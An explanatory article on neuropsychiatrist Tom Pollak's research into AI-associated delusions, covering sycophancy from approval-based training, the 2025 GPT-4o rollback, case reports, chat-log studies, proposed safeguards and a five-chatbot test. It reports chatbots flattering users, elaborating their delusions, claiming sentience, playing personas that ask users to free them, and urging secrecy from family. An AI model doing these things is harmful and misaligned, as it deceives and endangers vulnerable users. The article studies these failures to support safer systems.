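# Tom Pollak on Sycophantic Chatbots and AI-Associated Delusions

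## Pollak's work in psychiatry and how chatbots entered it

Thomas A. Pollak is a neuropsychiatrist at King's College London who studies how long conversations with AI chatbots may feed delusions. Since early 2025, people in several countries have reported that they or their relatives came to hold elaborate false beliefs over weeks of talking to programs such as ChatGPT. Some believed the program had woken up, others that it had given them secret knowledge. The press called this "AI psychosis", but Pollak prefers "AI-associated delusions". He is the last author of *Delusions by design?*, by Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues, a paper first released in 2025 on how everyday chatbots might feed delusions.

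Pollak began studying chatbots late in his career. He is Reader in Immunopsychiatry at King's College London, a senior academic post in the study of how the immune system affects mental illness, and an honorary consultant neuropsychiatrist at South London and Maudsley NHS Foundation Trust. According to his university profile page, *Thomas Pollak*, he trained in psychology, medicine, psychiatry and neurology, and in 2015 won a Wellcome Trust fellowship to study the antibodies that cause autoimmune encephalitis, brain inflammation in which the immune system attacks the body's own tissue. He also helps run a clinic at King's College Hospital for people who have or may have the disease.

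### Autoimmune psychosis

In autoimmune psychosis, antibodies bind to proteins on the surface of a person's own brain cells, and the person develops delusions or hallucinations with few or no neurological signs. Such a patient can look like someone with schizophrenia but need treatment aimed at the immune system. A psychiatrist who sees these cases learns to ask what is causing a delusion, because the cause may not be apparent from the delusion itself.

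*Autoimmune psychosis* (Pollak, Lennox and colleagues, 2020) reproduces the case of a 31-year-old woman with delusions, agitation and mood changes. Her doctors first suspected a viral infection of the brain, then diagnosed catatonic schizophrenia. It took 21 months before an antibody screen led them to diagnose encephalitis. Immunotherapy succeeded, and her brain scan, which had shown low activity across the cortex, returned to normal.

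The paper, which appeared online in October 2019, is an international consensus on how to recognise such patients, with 28 authors. King's credits Pollak with leading the team. He is the first and corresponding author, though Karl Bechter of Ulm University wrote the initial working draft. The criteria have three grades:

- A *possible* case needs psychotic symptoms that came on within three months, plus at least one of seven warning signs, among them unexplained seizures, catatonia, a recent tumour and a bad reaction to antipsychotic drugs.
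- A *probable* case needs test results as well. Either excess white cells in the fluid around the brain or a particular pattern on an MRI scan is enough. Otherwise the patient needs two weaker findings, one of which can be an antibody in the blood.
- A *definite* case needs the antibody in the fluid around the brain.

An antibody in the blood is weak evidence by itself, partly because Pollak and his co-author Angela Vincent found similar antibodies in a few healthy people.

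Some neurologists reject the category. Cabrera-Maqueda, Planagumà and colleagues (2025), in *Autoimmune neuropsychiatric disorders manifesting with psychosis*, argue that it describes known forms of encephalitis and other autoimmune illnesses that sometimes begin with psychosis, not a separate disease. They cite a study that found no such antibodies in the blood or brain fluid of 105 consecutive patients with a first episode of psychosis, and they add that the criteria have missed confirmed cases of encephalitis. More broadly, they object that a label based on a shared symptom groups together patients with different illnesses. This worry seems fair, and Pollak raises a related one about the name "AI psychosis". Even so, his critics share the premise that matters most for the chatbot work, that psychosis is a syndrome with many possible causes, some of them treatable.

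### Psychosis, delusion, chatbot, sycophancy

*Psychosis* is a syndrome in which a person loses contact with reality. It can include delusions, hallucinations and disordered thought, and sometimes changes in how the person moves. Someone in a severe episode might hear voices, pace erratically and be unable to form a coherent sentence.

A *delusion*, one part of that picture, is a false belief that a person holds firmly despite evidence to the contrary and that is out of keeping with the beliefs of their community. In *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, a 2026 interview on The Thinking Mind Podcast, the psychiatrist Alex Curmi gave Pollak the example of a man who believes that MI6 is watching him, tapes up his windows and stays away from work. The man's behaviour matters as well as his belief, because psychiatrists mostly step in when a belief leads to harm or stops someone from functioning.

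Pollak accepts this as a working definition but thinks it is shaky, especially the part about community. As a junior doctor he would ring a patient's family, or ask a priest or an imam, to find out whether an odd-sounding belief was normal where the patient came from. That check assumes that the community is large enough to consult and that its standards stay the same, though standards sometimes change. Pollak told Curmi that in the early days of the internet, a patient who thought companies were steering people's thoughts online was clearly deluded, but today the same claim roughly describes social media algorithms. A person who spends most of the day with a chatbot may also come to treat it as the only authority worth asking, and the belief would then fit a community made up of only that person and the chatbot.

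A *chatbot* is a program that converses in ordinary language. The chatbots discussed here, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, run on large language models, which learn patterns from huge amounts of text and use them to produce new text. A user can ask ChatGPT which running shoes to buy, then discuss a quarrel with a sister in the same conversation.

*Sycophancy* is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or affirm users even when doing so makes its answers less accurate or works against the users' interests. For example, if a user says he is about to quit his job and put his savings into an untested invention, a sycophantic chatbot would praise his courage without asking about the money.

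### How training on approval produces flattery

Engineers can build a flattering chatbot without meaning to. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, described its training process in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Engineers start with a model that has already learned from a large body of text. They then train it on examples of good answers, some from people and some from other models. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces several answers to a prompt, and reward signals score each one. The engineers then adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

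A reward signal measures some quality the company wants, such as correctness, safety or whether users like the answer. The company has to decide how much each should count, and that decision can change which replies training favours. For example, on a scale from 0 to 1, a flattering reply to the man with the invention might score 0.4 for accuracy and 0.9 for user approval, while a candid reply might score 0.7 and 0.5. (These numbers are invented; OpenAI has not published its own.) If accuracy makes up 80 per cent of the total and approval the rest, the candid reply scores higher, by 0.66 to 0.50. If accuracy makes up only 40 per cent, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.70 to 0.58, and training pushes the model towards flattery across a vast number of conversations.

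User approval is a reasonable thing to measure, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong with the answer. But people also tend to like hearing that they are right, and a rating given seconds after reading a reply doesn't measure how the advice turned out.

### From a hypothesis to the first cases

In August 2023, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard asked in an editorial whether chatbots would generate delusions in people prone to psychosis. He reasoned that the exchange feels so much like talking to a real person that users easily get the impression that someone is there, while the program's inner workings are obscure enough to invite speculation and paranoia. He had no series of patients to report, and Dolan (2025), in *ChatGPT psychosis?*, recalls that the warning sounded speculative at the time. Two years later, Østergaard returned to the subject in *Generative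 Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Delusions* (2025), subtitled "From Guesswork to Emerging Cases". He was still cautious about what the cases proved. In Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, he called for systematic research in a field with a growing number of anecdotes and little evidence.

Pollak's own project began at the end of 2024 and focused on much the same group of people. He had met patients with established psychosis diagnoses who were using chatbots in a way he was beginning to think was unhealthy and possibly feeding their delusions. He told The Thinking Mind Podcast that this was far from obvious at the time and felt mainly like an interesting research question.

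There was also a theoretical reason to expect trouble. In one kind of experiment, people watch two dots move on a screen, sometimes in a coordinated way and sometimes more or less at random, and describe what is happening. People with psychotic disorders, or a tendency towards psychosis, are quicker to see intention in the movement and to say, for example, that one dot is chasing the other. A chatbot seems far more like a thinking being than a dot does, because it responds in fluent sentences to what the user has just said. Someone who readily sees a mind at work might therefore be especially open to its influence. These experiments do not show that chatbots cause delusions, but they explain why Pollak looked first at people who were already ill.

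Then, in about March or April 2025, Pollak recalls, he and his colleagues began to receive reports that did not fit. Some concerned people with a psychosis diagnosis, but most concerned people without one, which surprised the team so much that they doubted it. Many of the reports came from journalists rather than doctors, which was also unusual. Pollak has since spoken to many people who have had such episodes, as research participants or advisers, but he told Curmi that no one had referred such patients to his team in normal clinical work. His first-hand knowledge therefore comes largely from people who recognised what had happened to them and came forward, and they may well differ from those who did not.

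Pollak's group had set out to ask whether people with psychosis were especially vulnerable to a humanlike system. Because of the reports, it also had to ask what the newly affected people believed and whether theirs was the same kind of condition as schizophrenia.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Pollak links the timing of the reports to a particular model then in use. This was most likely GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, which OpenAI had to partly withdraw that spring because it was sycophantic.

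OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, called the withdrawn version "overly flattering or agreeable" and said the company had given too much weight to short-term feedback. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) dates that statement to 29 April and describes widespread complaints that the model had supported outright delusions.

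In a longer account on 2 May, OpenAI said that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, and acknowledged that this could pose a risk to mental health. The update had combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but the company believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the problem worse, though it had no evidence that memory did so generally.

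A few of OpenAI's expert testers reported before the launch that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, trial users seemed to like the new version, and none of the company's pre-release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI went with the positive results, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". The trial was very unlikely to catch the fault because it relied partly on the same kind of approval that had helped to produce it.

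Given the dates, this update is unlikely to have caused the cases that Pollak remembers. Users had the new version for five days at most, at the very end of the period he names. It was released on 24 April, so it cannot explain reports from March, such as the writer Tyler Alterman's widely shared account, published on 13 March, of a relative whom a ChatGPT persona called "Nova" had drawn into helping it preserve itself. Five days is also too short to account for a typical case from beginning to end. Pollak told The Thinking Mind Podcast that he had not seen a case develop over just a few days, and that a week was about the lower end. The withdrawn version might still have contributed to a case in someone who was already weeks into an episode.

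GPT-4o as a whole is a more plausible cause. OpenAI had launched it in May 2024, had since made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness, and said it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in the model "for a while". Earlier versions could have had a milder form of the same fault for months. That would fit Pollak's dates, and would also mean that the rollback did not necessarily end the problem, since it returned users to one of those versions. This is still only a match in timing. Pollak was recalling, about a year later, when reports reached him, and the episodes themselves must have begun earlier. Growing chatbot use and the press attention that followed the first stories would also have brought more cases to light.

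The work at King's has since broadened. King's College London lists among Pollak's research an ongoing project called Mind, Mental Health and AI, which studies how AI affects mental health and human psychology and aims to develop safer systems and ways to support people's resilience. A King's research group called LAMBDA (Looking After Minds and Brains in the Digital Age) has also set up a series of workshops for 2026 on how chatbots affect belief, emotion and behaviour. King's College London's *AI Mental Health Safety Workshop* announced speakers for the first workshop, including Joshua Au-Yeung, who developed a test of how chatbots respond to delusional users, and Etienne Brisson of the Human Line Project, a Canadian organisation that collects accounts from people whom chatbots have harmed.

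## The argument of "Delusions by design?"

Morrin and eleven colleagues posted the paper on 10 July 2025 on PsyArXiv, a site where psychologists share work before peer review. They last edited it on 22 August, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2025). In March 2026 The Lancet Psychiatry published a peer-reviewed version under a new title, *Artificial intelligence-associated delusions and large language models* (Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues).

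*Delusions by design?* draws on published accounts, 17 in the preprint and 20 in the journal article. Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, describe all 20 as media reports. Journalists can reconstruct what someone believed and typed but seldom know the person's full psychiatric history, and the cases they report tend to be dramatic. Researchers can use such reports to infer how an episode might unfold, but not how often episodes happen or what would have happened without the chatbot.

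In a conference abstract on about 15 cases, Morrin and colleagues sort the beliefs into three groups. Some people thought they had received a spiritual revelation, some thought the AI was sentient or godlike, and some developed romantic delusions about it.

The new title reflects a shift in the argument. In the preprint's abstract, Morrin and colleagues wrote that chatbots may "mirror, validate or amplify" delusional content, particularly in users already vulnerable to psychosis. The journal version's title drops the word "psychosis", and its subtitle refers to "mechanisms of delusion co-creation". Both versions propose safeguards.

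### From a practical question to a closed loop

The mechanism is a sequence of small steps, and the first few look harmless:

1. The user asks for practical help and gets it.
2. Useful, friendly answers build trust, so the user comes back more often and stays longer.
3. The talk turns to personal troubles, philosophy or religion, where answers are hard to check.
4. The chatbot affirms what the user suggests and adds to it.
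5. The user takes the reply as support and returns with a stronger version of the idea.
6. The user stops testing the idea against other people's views, and may act on it.

The feedback loop forms because a chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far, including a strange idea and the chatbot's earlier approval of it. Morrin said in Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* that this feedback might deepen and sustain delusions in a way not seen before.

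Pollak and his colleagues call the gradual movement away from shared reality *epistemic drift*. On The Thinking Mind Podcast, he compared it to jailbreaking, in which someone gets a chatbot to produce forbidden material by approaching it indirectly. Even in early 2025, he said, a chatbot would almost certainly have disagreed with a user who announced that he had special powers and could fly off a building. A user who began by saying he felt unusually energetic could gradually lead the chatbot to go along with the same claim, without meaning to manipulate it.

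The case of Jim, a 51-year-old sign-maker from England's West Country, follows the sequence closely. The Observer told his story in an investigation that the Pulitzer Center republished as *AI Psychosis* (2026). Jim began using Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, to find ways of earning money from home, asking how to build a website and which scratch cards had the best odds. Within days he was talking to it for hours at a time, and the subjects soon included God and quantum mechanics. When he asked what would happen to time and gravity if language replaced space in Einstein's equations, Grok offered to explore the question "philosophically and theoretically", whereas a physicist might have told him that it had no clear meaning.

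By spring 2025 Jim believed the chatbot was alive. He stopped sleeping, saw lines of code while walking his dogs and thought he was dying of a brain haemorrhage. His family took him to several emergency departments, which sent him home. His family also encouraged him to use his laptop because nothing else kept him still, not realising that this kept the loop going. In April he damaged a neighbour's property to force a medical assessment, and the authorities detained him under the Mental Health Act. His doctors now attribute the episode to his chatbot use, though nobody made the connection for months.

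Jim had never had psychosis or mania before, but he had been diagnosed with ADHD and post-traumatic stress disorder, had smoked cannabis from the age of 13, and had briefly been addicted to heroin in his twenties. His case illustrates the sequence well, but it cannot show how much he was already at risk.

Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, call the loop "bidirectional belief amplification" and tested it in a simulation. One copy of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played a user with some degree of paranoia, and another played the chatbot. They held 300 conversations of ten turns each about a worrying event at work. Paranoia on either side increased paranoia on the other. This is decent evidence that a chatbot will adapt to a paranoid user, but weak evidence about people, since no person took part and the researchers had instructed some of the chatbots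 to reinforce paranoia.

### The user's side

Most heavy users do not become deluded, so the explanation must also involve something about the user. One possible factor is the readiness to see intention that first interested Pollak. Augustin and colleagues add another, the tendency in psychosis to reach firm conclusions on little evidence. They doubt that such biases explain the cases in previously healthy people, which they think might be better compared to ordinary confirmation bias or the social pressure in cults.

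Pollak told The Thinking Mind Podcast that the chatbot use becomes compulsive early on. People enjoy it and often feel they are on an intellectual journey. Some talk to the chatbot for 16 hours a day and stop sleeping or eating. Lost sleep can bring on mania, so a user who stays up all night may get more of the chatbot's suggestions and also become more open to them.

The compulsive use led Pollak to a hypothesis about dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain's reward system. His team thought it might be seeing more cases than expected among people with neurodevelopmental diagnoses, some of whom may take stimulants that affect dopamine. The team reasoned that if dopamine matters, older people starting dopamine-boosting drugs for Parkinson's disease should also be at risk. Over the following months, it heard of a few such cases. The successful prediction is some evidence for the hypothesis,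 but the cases are few, the team had reason to notice them, and Parkinson's drugs can cause delusions and compulsive behaviour in people who never use a chatbot.

### From mirroring to co-creation

Pollak told The Thinking Mind Podcast that the most unusual part of AI-associated delusions is that the chatbot elaborates on the user's delusion rather than simply agreeing with it. He estimates that in at least two thirds of the cases his team has seen, much of the delusion's content first came from the chatbot.

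Augustin and colleagues describe a man who asked ChatGPT to check a Chinese food receipt for hidden messages. The chatbot added details to his suspicion, claiming to find references to his mother, a former girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic symbol. When his mother grew angry that he had switched off a shared printer, the chatbot suggested that her reaction fitted someone protecting "a surveillance asset".

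Augustin and colleagues distinguish three kinds of chatbot behaviour that could contribute to such an exchange. A chatbot adopts the user's wording and sentence structure, generates new content from the user's history and ideas, and approves without challenge. Only the last is sycophancy, so a chatbot that never flattered anyone could still find a secret message in a receipt if a user asked for one. Augustin and colleagues hypothesise that the three behaviours combine in an "amplification spiral".

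Pollak also finds that similar characters recur in the more harmful cases. The chatbot often plays a female character with a name such as Nova or Aura, who says that the technology company has imprisoned her and asks the user to free her. Strangers are unlikely to invent the same name independently, which supports his view that the material comes from the chatbot, although some users may have read about earlier cases.

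The two-thirds figure is uncertain because it is an estimate given in an interview and the cases are not a random sample. Pollak's team has access to the Human Line Project's collection of 376 self-reported psychiatric emergencies, according to the Pulitzer Center article. People who contact a group for those harmed by chatbots may be more likely than others to see the chatbot as the source of their ideas. Pollak calls publicly available cases "fairly worthless" as epidemiology, since nobody knows how many users they come from.

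### Folie à deux

Several research groups have compared the process to *folie à deux*, a rare condition in which two people come to share a delusion. Pollak, who has seen one case, told The Thinking Mind Podcast that in the classic case reports the two people are close but unequal. The one who first voices the delusion has some power over the other, who may be much younger or have a learning disability or dementia. He sees a similar inequality between a fallible person and a chatbot that people describe as omniscient.

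"Delusions by design?", which Pollak wrote with Augustin and Morrin, uses the comparison with folie à deux only as a metaphor. Augustin and colleagues say that there is no dominant partner with a ready-made delusion to pass on, and that a chatbot holds no beliefs of its own. The podcast has a slightly different emphasis, but the two positions are compatible because a chatbot can have authority over a user without being deluded. The analogy is useful because it describes a closed pair, with no third person to object. Doctors have traditionally treated folie à deux by separating the two people, after which the more passive one sometimes recovers. If chatbot cases work similarly, some users should improve once they stop talking to the chatbot.

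### Evidence from chat logs

Logs are better evidence than memory about who said what. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The researchers drew up 28 codes, including one for the chatbot implying that it is sentient, and used a Gemini model to apply them to every message. When they checked 560 judgements by hand, the model's judgement matched the human majority's 78 per cent of the time.

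The chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70 per cent of their messages. They gave the user or the user's ideas grand significance in 37.5 per cent and misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2 per cent. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5 per cent of their own messages. These numbers support Pollak's view that chatbots do more than agree, but they do not test his two-thirds estimate, because counting how often users and chatbots voice an idea does not show who voiced it first. They also do not describe ordinary chatbot use, since the researchers excluded logs without signs of delusion.

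In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) used the order of messages in chat logs from 19 people to estimate how user and chatbot influenced each other. In their model, each delusional message makes later ones more likely from either speaker. Each influence has an initial strength and a half-life, which is the number of turns the affected speaker takes before the influence fades by half. The effects of successive messages can add up if the earlier ones haven't yet faded.

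| Influence | Initial strength | Half-life in turns | Average accumulated influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

The strengths are in log-odds, where an increase of 0.7 roughly doubles the odds that a message endorses a delusion. A user's delusional message strongly affects the chatbot's next reply, but the effect fades almost at once. The chatbot's effect on the user is weaker but lasts longer, and when Mehta and colleagues removed it, their model fitted the logs significantly worse. The largest accumulated influence was the chatbot's on itself, at 1.09, or about triple the odds, so a chatbot that has written something delusional tends to continue.

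The sharpest rises follow the user's messages, but this does not necessarily count against Pollak, because the researchers labelled each message only as endorsing a delusion or not. If a user writes that he feels chosen, and the chatbot replies by giving him a mission and an enemy, both messages get the same label. Users could therefore start most delusions while chatbots supplied most of the content, and the labels would not show it. The result is harder to reconcile with explanations that rest mainly on sycophancy, since a chatbot that stays consistent with its own earlier replies could prolong a delusion without flattering anyone.

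### Can a chatbot cause psychosis de novo?

In the preprint, Morrin and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether chatbot use had led, or could lead, to new psychosis in people who were not already vulnerable. In a later conference abstract, they described the evidence as pointing to reinforced delusions rather than new cases of schizophrenia. In June 2026, Augustin and colleagues wrote that no reported case had established causation.

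Sceptics argue that chatbots merely reveal an illness that would have developed anyway. The psychiatrist Taylor gives a milder version of this view in Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis*, noting that psychosis often starts when a person with an underlying vulnerability goes through something upsetting, such as a first experience with a strong drug or the end of a relationship. A chatbot might then be a real trigger, but other triggers could have had the same effect. Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, add that people with psychosis have always included the technology of their day in their delusions. They doubt that this is a new condition, though they accept that a chatbot differs from a book or a film because it converses.

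Mehta and colleagues point out that a chatbot message encouraging a delusion does not show that the delusion became stronger than it would have after a different reply. Contradicting a deluded person often fails too. Testing the effect directly would mean giving people encouraging or discouraging replies at random, which would be unethical. In their own analysis, delusional chatbot messages help predict later delusional messages from the user. But the analysis cannot rule out a common cause, such as a worsening manic episode, and its labels don't measure how firmly people believed what they typed.

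On The Thinking Mind Podcast, Pollak first responds to the unmasking argument by pointing to age. Schizophrenia-like psychosis usually appears in the late teens or early twenties, whereas the people in his data tend to be in their mid-thirties or older. This makes it less likely that most of them were about to develop schizophrenia. But mania and delusional disorder can begin later, and Pollak himself compares many of these grandiose beliefs to those of a manic psychosis, so unmasked mania would fit his data fairly well. The people who report their cases may also be older than those who do not.

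He also argues from recovery that chatbots do more than unmask schizophrenia. If they only unmasked it, one would expect the illness to continue without the chatbot and a second opinion to make little difference. But in one or two cases, people took their ideas to a second chatbot, which told them that the ideas made no sense and that they might be in trouble. This is suggestive, but someone who seeks a second opinion may already have doubts, and brief psychotic episodes can end on their own. Pollak concedes that some people get worse even after contact stops. He expects some cases to involve strong existing risk factors and others to involve fewer.

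The best single case against pure unmasking is one from Denmark that Østergaard and a colleague described in August 2026. A man in his twenties, with no personal or family history of mental illness and no drug use, was working on his master's thesis. He gave ChatGPT about 200 pages of his diary and asked for a psychological assessment, and the answer made him feel that ChatGPT knew him. Over the following weeks he came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement and could predict the stock market to protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT encouraged him and urged him to keep his thoughts from people who did not understand.

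The man entered hospital with a manic episode, but his doctors didn't learn how important ChatGPT had been until about six months after his discharge, when he read a newspaper article about similar cases and contacted the journalist. His psychiatrist then read the whole chat log. The man had never taken the antipsychotic his doctors prescribed, yet three weeks after leaving hospital he was free of delusions, and after seven months he was well and working.

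The two authors agree with their patient that he would not have become ill without ChatGPT, though they acknowledge that nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. They seem overconfident. He was under strain from serious illness in his family, bipolar disorder often begins with a manic episode in the twenties, and seven months is too short to rule out another episode. The case also fits Pollak's replies badly, because the man was young and kept talking to ChatGPT in hospital, where it continued to confirm his ideas while his symptoms appeared to ease.

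Health records cover far more people in less detail. Petrova (2026), in *AI and mental health*, reports that Østergaard's group searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in the Central Denmark Region and found 38 whose chatbot use had potentially harmful consequences, including 11 whose delusions worsened. Another 32 had used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive. Staff did not routinely ask about chatbots, so the search probably missed cases. Because everyone in it was already a psychiatric patient, it is better evidence on whether chatbots worsen an illness than on whether they start one.

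An American study comes closer to the de novo question. It appeared in JAMA Psychiatry on 7 October, and Psychiatric News covered it the same day in *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). The researchers searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. According to Lee (2026), in the Korean-language *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가*, they judged that chatbot use had worsened psychotic symptoms in 28 patients. The chatbot had amplified existing distorted thinking in 18 of them and had been a catalyst in someone without symptoms in only three cases.

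Seventeen of the 28, or 61 per cent, were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with three of 17 patients who used chatbots for everyday purposes. Dolan (2026), in *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real*, suggests from this that people in a first episode may be especially vulnerable. Symptoms often build up for months before anyone diagnoses a first episode, so the diagnosis doesn't show that these 17 were healthy before they used a chatbot. The researchers identified only three catalyst cases, so at least 14 of the 17 fell outside that group. The most common pattern in the records is closer to the one the preprint proposed in 2025, in which a chatbot reinforces the ideas of someone who is already becoming ill. Three possible exceptions are too few to establish psychosis de novo, but medical notes are also a poor source of evidence for it, because they seldom record what a person believed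 before the first long conversation.

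## The proposed safeguards and what tests of chatbots show

Morrin and colleagues expect people with psychosis to keep using chatbots, think some may benefit, and do not tell them to stay away. Sapatkin (2025), in *How popular AIs may be fueling psychosis*, describes one of their suggestions, that a person who hears a few hostile voices might spend less time rehearsing arguments with the voices if there were a calm, predictable program to talk to. The safeguards are meant to change what the chatbot does when such a person starts to become ill.

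Morrin and colleagues propose that a chatbot act as an "epistemic ally", where *epistemic* means to do with knowledge and belief. An epistemic ally helps someone keep checking their beliefs against shared reality, and so helps prevent a relapse. This differs from the role of a therapist, who treats an illness, or a friend, who offers company. This is an ambitious role for a chatbot, which knows little about a user's life beyond what the user types. But it can compare new messages with notes the user wrote while well, and much of the proposal depends on that comparison.

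### Four tools for people who have been ill before

An invented patient, Anna, illustrates how the tools might work. She once believed for two months that radio presenters were sending her coded messages, and she is now well.

With a *personalised instruction protocol*, the patient writes standing instructions for the chatbot, ideally with a clinician. According to Sapatkin, these can list the themes of past delusions and the early warning signs of a relapse, and give the chatbot permission to step in gently if they return. Anna and her nurse list hidden messages in broadcasts as a theme, and several nights of poor sleep and not answering her sister's calls as warning signs. Anna also writes an "anchoring message", a note to herself for times when she is unsure what is real.

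Eight months later, at three in the morning, Anna asks the chatbot to compare the wording of three weather forecasts and find the pattern. Without the instructions, it might well find one, as ChatGPT did in the food receipt. With them, it would decline, point out that the request matches her list, and show her the note. This could be a mistake, since she might be writing an essay about forecasting. If the chatbot interrupts her too often, she will probably switch the instructions off. She would also lose some privacy, because the company that runs the chatbot would hold a summary of her psychiatric history.

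In a *reflective check-in*, the chatbot pauses to ask the user to take stock. Anna and her nurse could schedule one for every long conversation, and the chatbot would ask how she has been sleeping and whether she has discussed her latest idea with anyone. This could catch epistemic drift, which can happen without any single message looking alarming. But it relies on honest answers, and a user who finds the questions tiresome can open another chatbot that has no instructions. Every tool here has the same weakness, unless the plan somehow follows the patient from one product to the next.

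People make an advance statement while they are well to record how they want others to treat them if they become ill. For a *digital advance statement*, the patient and the clinical team work out how the patient's chatbot use might change early in a relapse, and specify how the chatbot should respond. In Anna's case, they might specify that it should stop discussing broadcasts and urge her to ring her nurse.

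Anna, now unwell, might say that the messages are real this time and tell the chatbot to delete the statement. It is hard to decide what the chatbot should do then. If it complies, the safeguard fails when she needs it. If it refuses, a company's product prevents an adult who may simply have changed her mind from deleting her own statement. One compromise would be to let her cancel at any time but delay the change by a few days.

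*Escalation safeguards* bring in another person when a conversation suggests serious danger. Anna could name her nurse as a contact, but the developer would have to build the system. In their 2026 conference abstract, Morrin and colleagues ask developers to include escalation protocols before releasing chatbots widely, along with reminders that the chatbot is not human and software that recognises psychotic content. In *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (2026), Nicholls, Hutto, Pollak and colleagues suggest that a chatbot should flag severe, immediate danger for human review and possible emergency referral, under strict privacy limits. They point out that clinicians, unlike AI companies, have a duty to protect people in such cases. OpenAI had voluntarily set up notifications for threats to others, but for self-harm it limited them to underage users.

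False alarms are a much bigger problem here, because so few users are in danger. Nicholls and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that 0.07 per cent of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Among 900 million users, that would be 630,000 people. Suppose the software caught 90 per cent of them and wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of everyone else (both rates are invented). It would flag 567,000 people correctly and about 9 million wrongly, or about 16 false alarms for every correct one. A plan like Anna's avoids much of this problem, because the chatbot checks for a few known signs in someone already known to be at risk.

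All four tools are still proposals. In 2025 Morrin and colleagues called for urgent trials, designed together with patients and clinicians. The Lancet Psychiatry version repeated the call for joint design, as the journalist Rachel Sim reported, and the conference abstract of July 2026 gives no trial results. *Does Conversational AI Amplify Delusion-Related Language?* (2026) offers some indirect support. In that study, adjusting a chatbot's replies to a running score of the delusion-related language in a user's messages substantially weakened the escalation of that language. But the score measures wording rather than conviction, and the study did not include plans written by patients.

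The tools also do little for people who have never had a diagnosis. Jim, the sign-maker, had no history of psychosis, so nobody would have listed the warning signs with him beforehand. People like him depend on the chatbot's default behavior.

### The five-chatbot experiment

Luke Nicholls, a psychologist at the City University of New York, led an experiment on that default behaviour. A researcher played "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation, in a conversation with GPT-5 on the ordinary ChatGPT site. The conversation lasted 116 turns, or roughly 22,000 words. By the end the chatbot had taken the name Anima and claimed to be conscious, and Lee thought he could edit reality.

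The researchers then gave this transcript to five chatbots, as though each had written the chatbot's half itself, and added a new message from Lee. In some messages he proposed stopping his medication, hiding his beliefs from his psychiatrist or cutting off his family. Each chatbot answered 12 of the new messages three times, once with no earlier conversation, once with the first 50 turns and once with all 116. It answered four more with the full transcript only, for a total of 200 replies across the five chatbots.

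Raters with psychology training scored each reply for ten behaviours, from 0 (absent) to 3 (strongly present), without knowing which chatbot had written it. The risk score is the average of four behaviours: accepting the delusion as true, adding to it, advising Lee to act on it, and making misleading claims about AI, such as that it has feelings. The safety score is the average of another four: challenging the delusion, showing concern, referring Lee to outside help, and calming things down. When three raters scored the same 40 replies, they agreed well, with a reliability of 0.86 out of 1.

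| Chatbot | Risk | Safety | With more of the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 | No significant change; risk already 1.65 with none |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 | Risk rose from 0.90 to 2.08 |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 | Risk rose from 0.77 to 2.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 | Safety rose from 1.96 to 2.79, then fell to 2.47 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 | Safety rose from 1.71 to 2.71, then levelled off |

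The gap between the top three models and the bottom two is large and statistically significant, but the differences within each group are not. The experiment therefore does not show that Grok is worse than GPT-4o. It used the original release of GPT-4o, not the withdrawn update, so the poor scores strengthen the case that the model was vulnerable well before April 2025. OpenAI also seems to have made quick progress, since GPT-5 helped build Lee's delusion in September 2025 and GPT-5.2 resisted it in December.

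The three riskier chatbots failed in different ways. GPT-4o mostly accepted what Lee said as true. Grok often treated his messages as an invitation to write fiction together. It sometimes wrote in its visible reasoning that he seemed to be role-playing, but it never asked him whether he was. Gemini tried to limit the damage without questioning the delusion. For example, it urged Lee to keep taking his mood stabilisers, but on the grounds that they protected his ability to catalogue glitches in the simulation. That reason would no longer apply if Lee decided that the simulation required something else.

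Given the same request with no earlier conversation, Gemini identified a warning sign of an approaching crisis. It evidently had the relevant clinical knowledge but stopped using it as the story developed. Anna's plan could have a similar problem, because a long enough conversation might weaken the effect of instructions written at the start.

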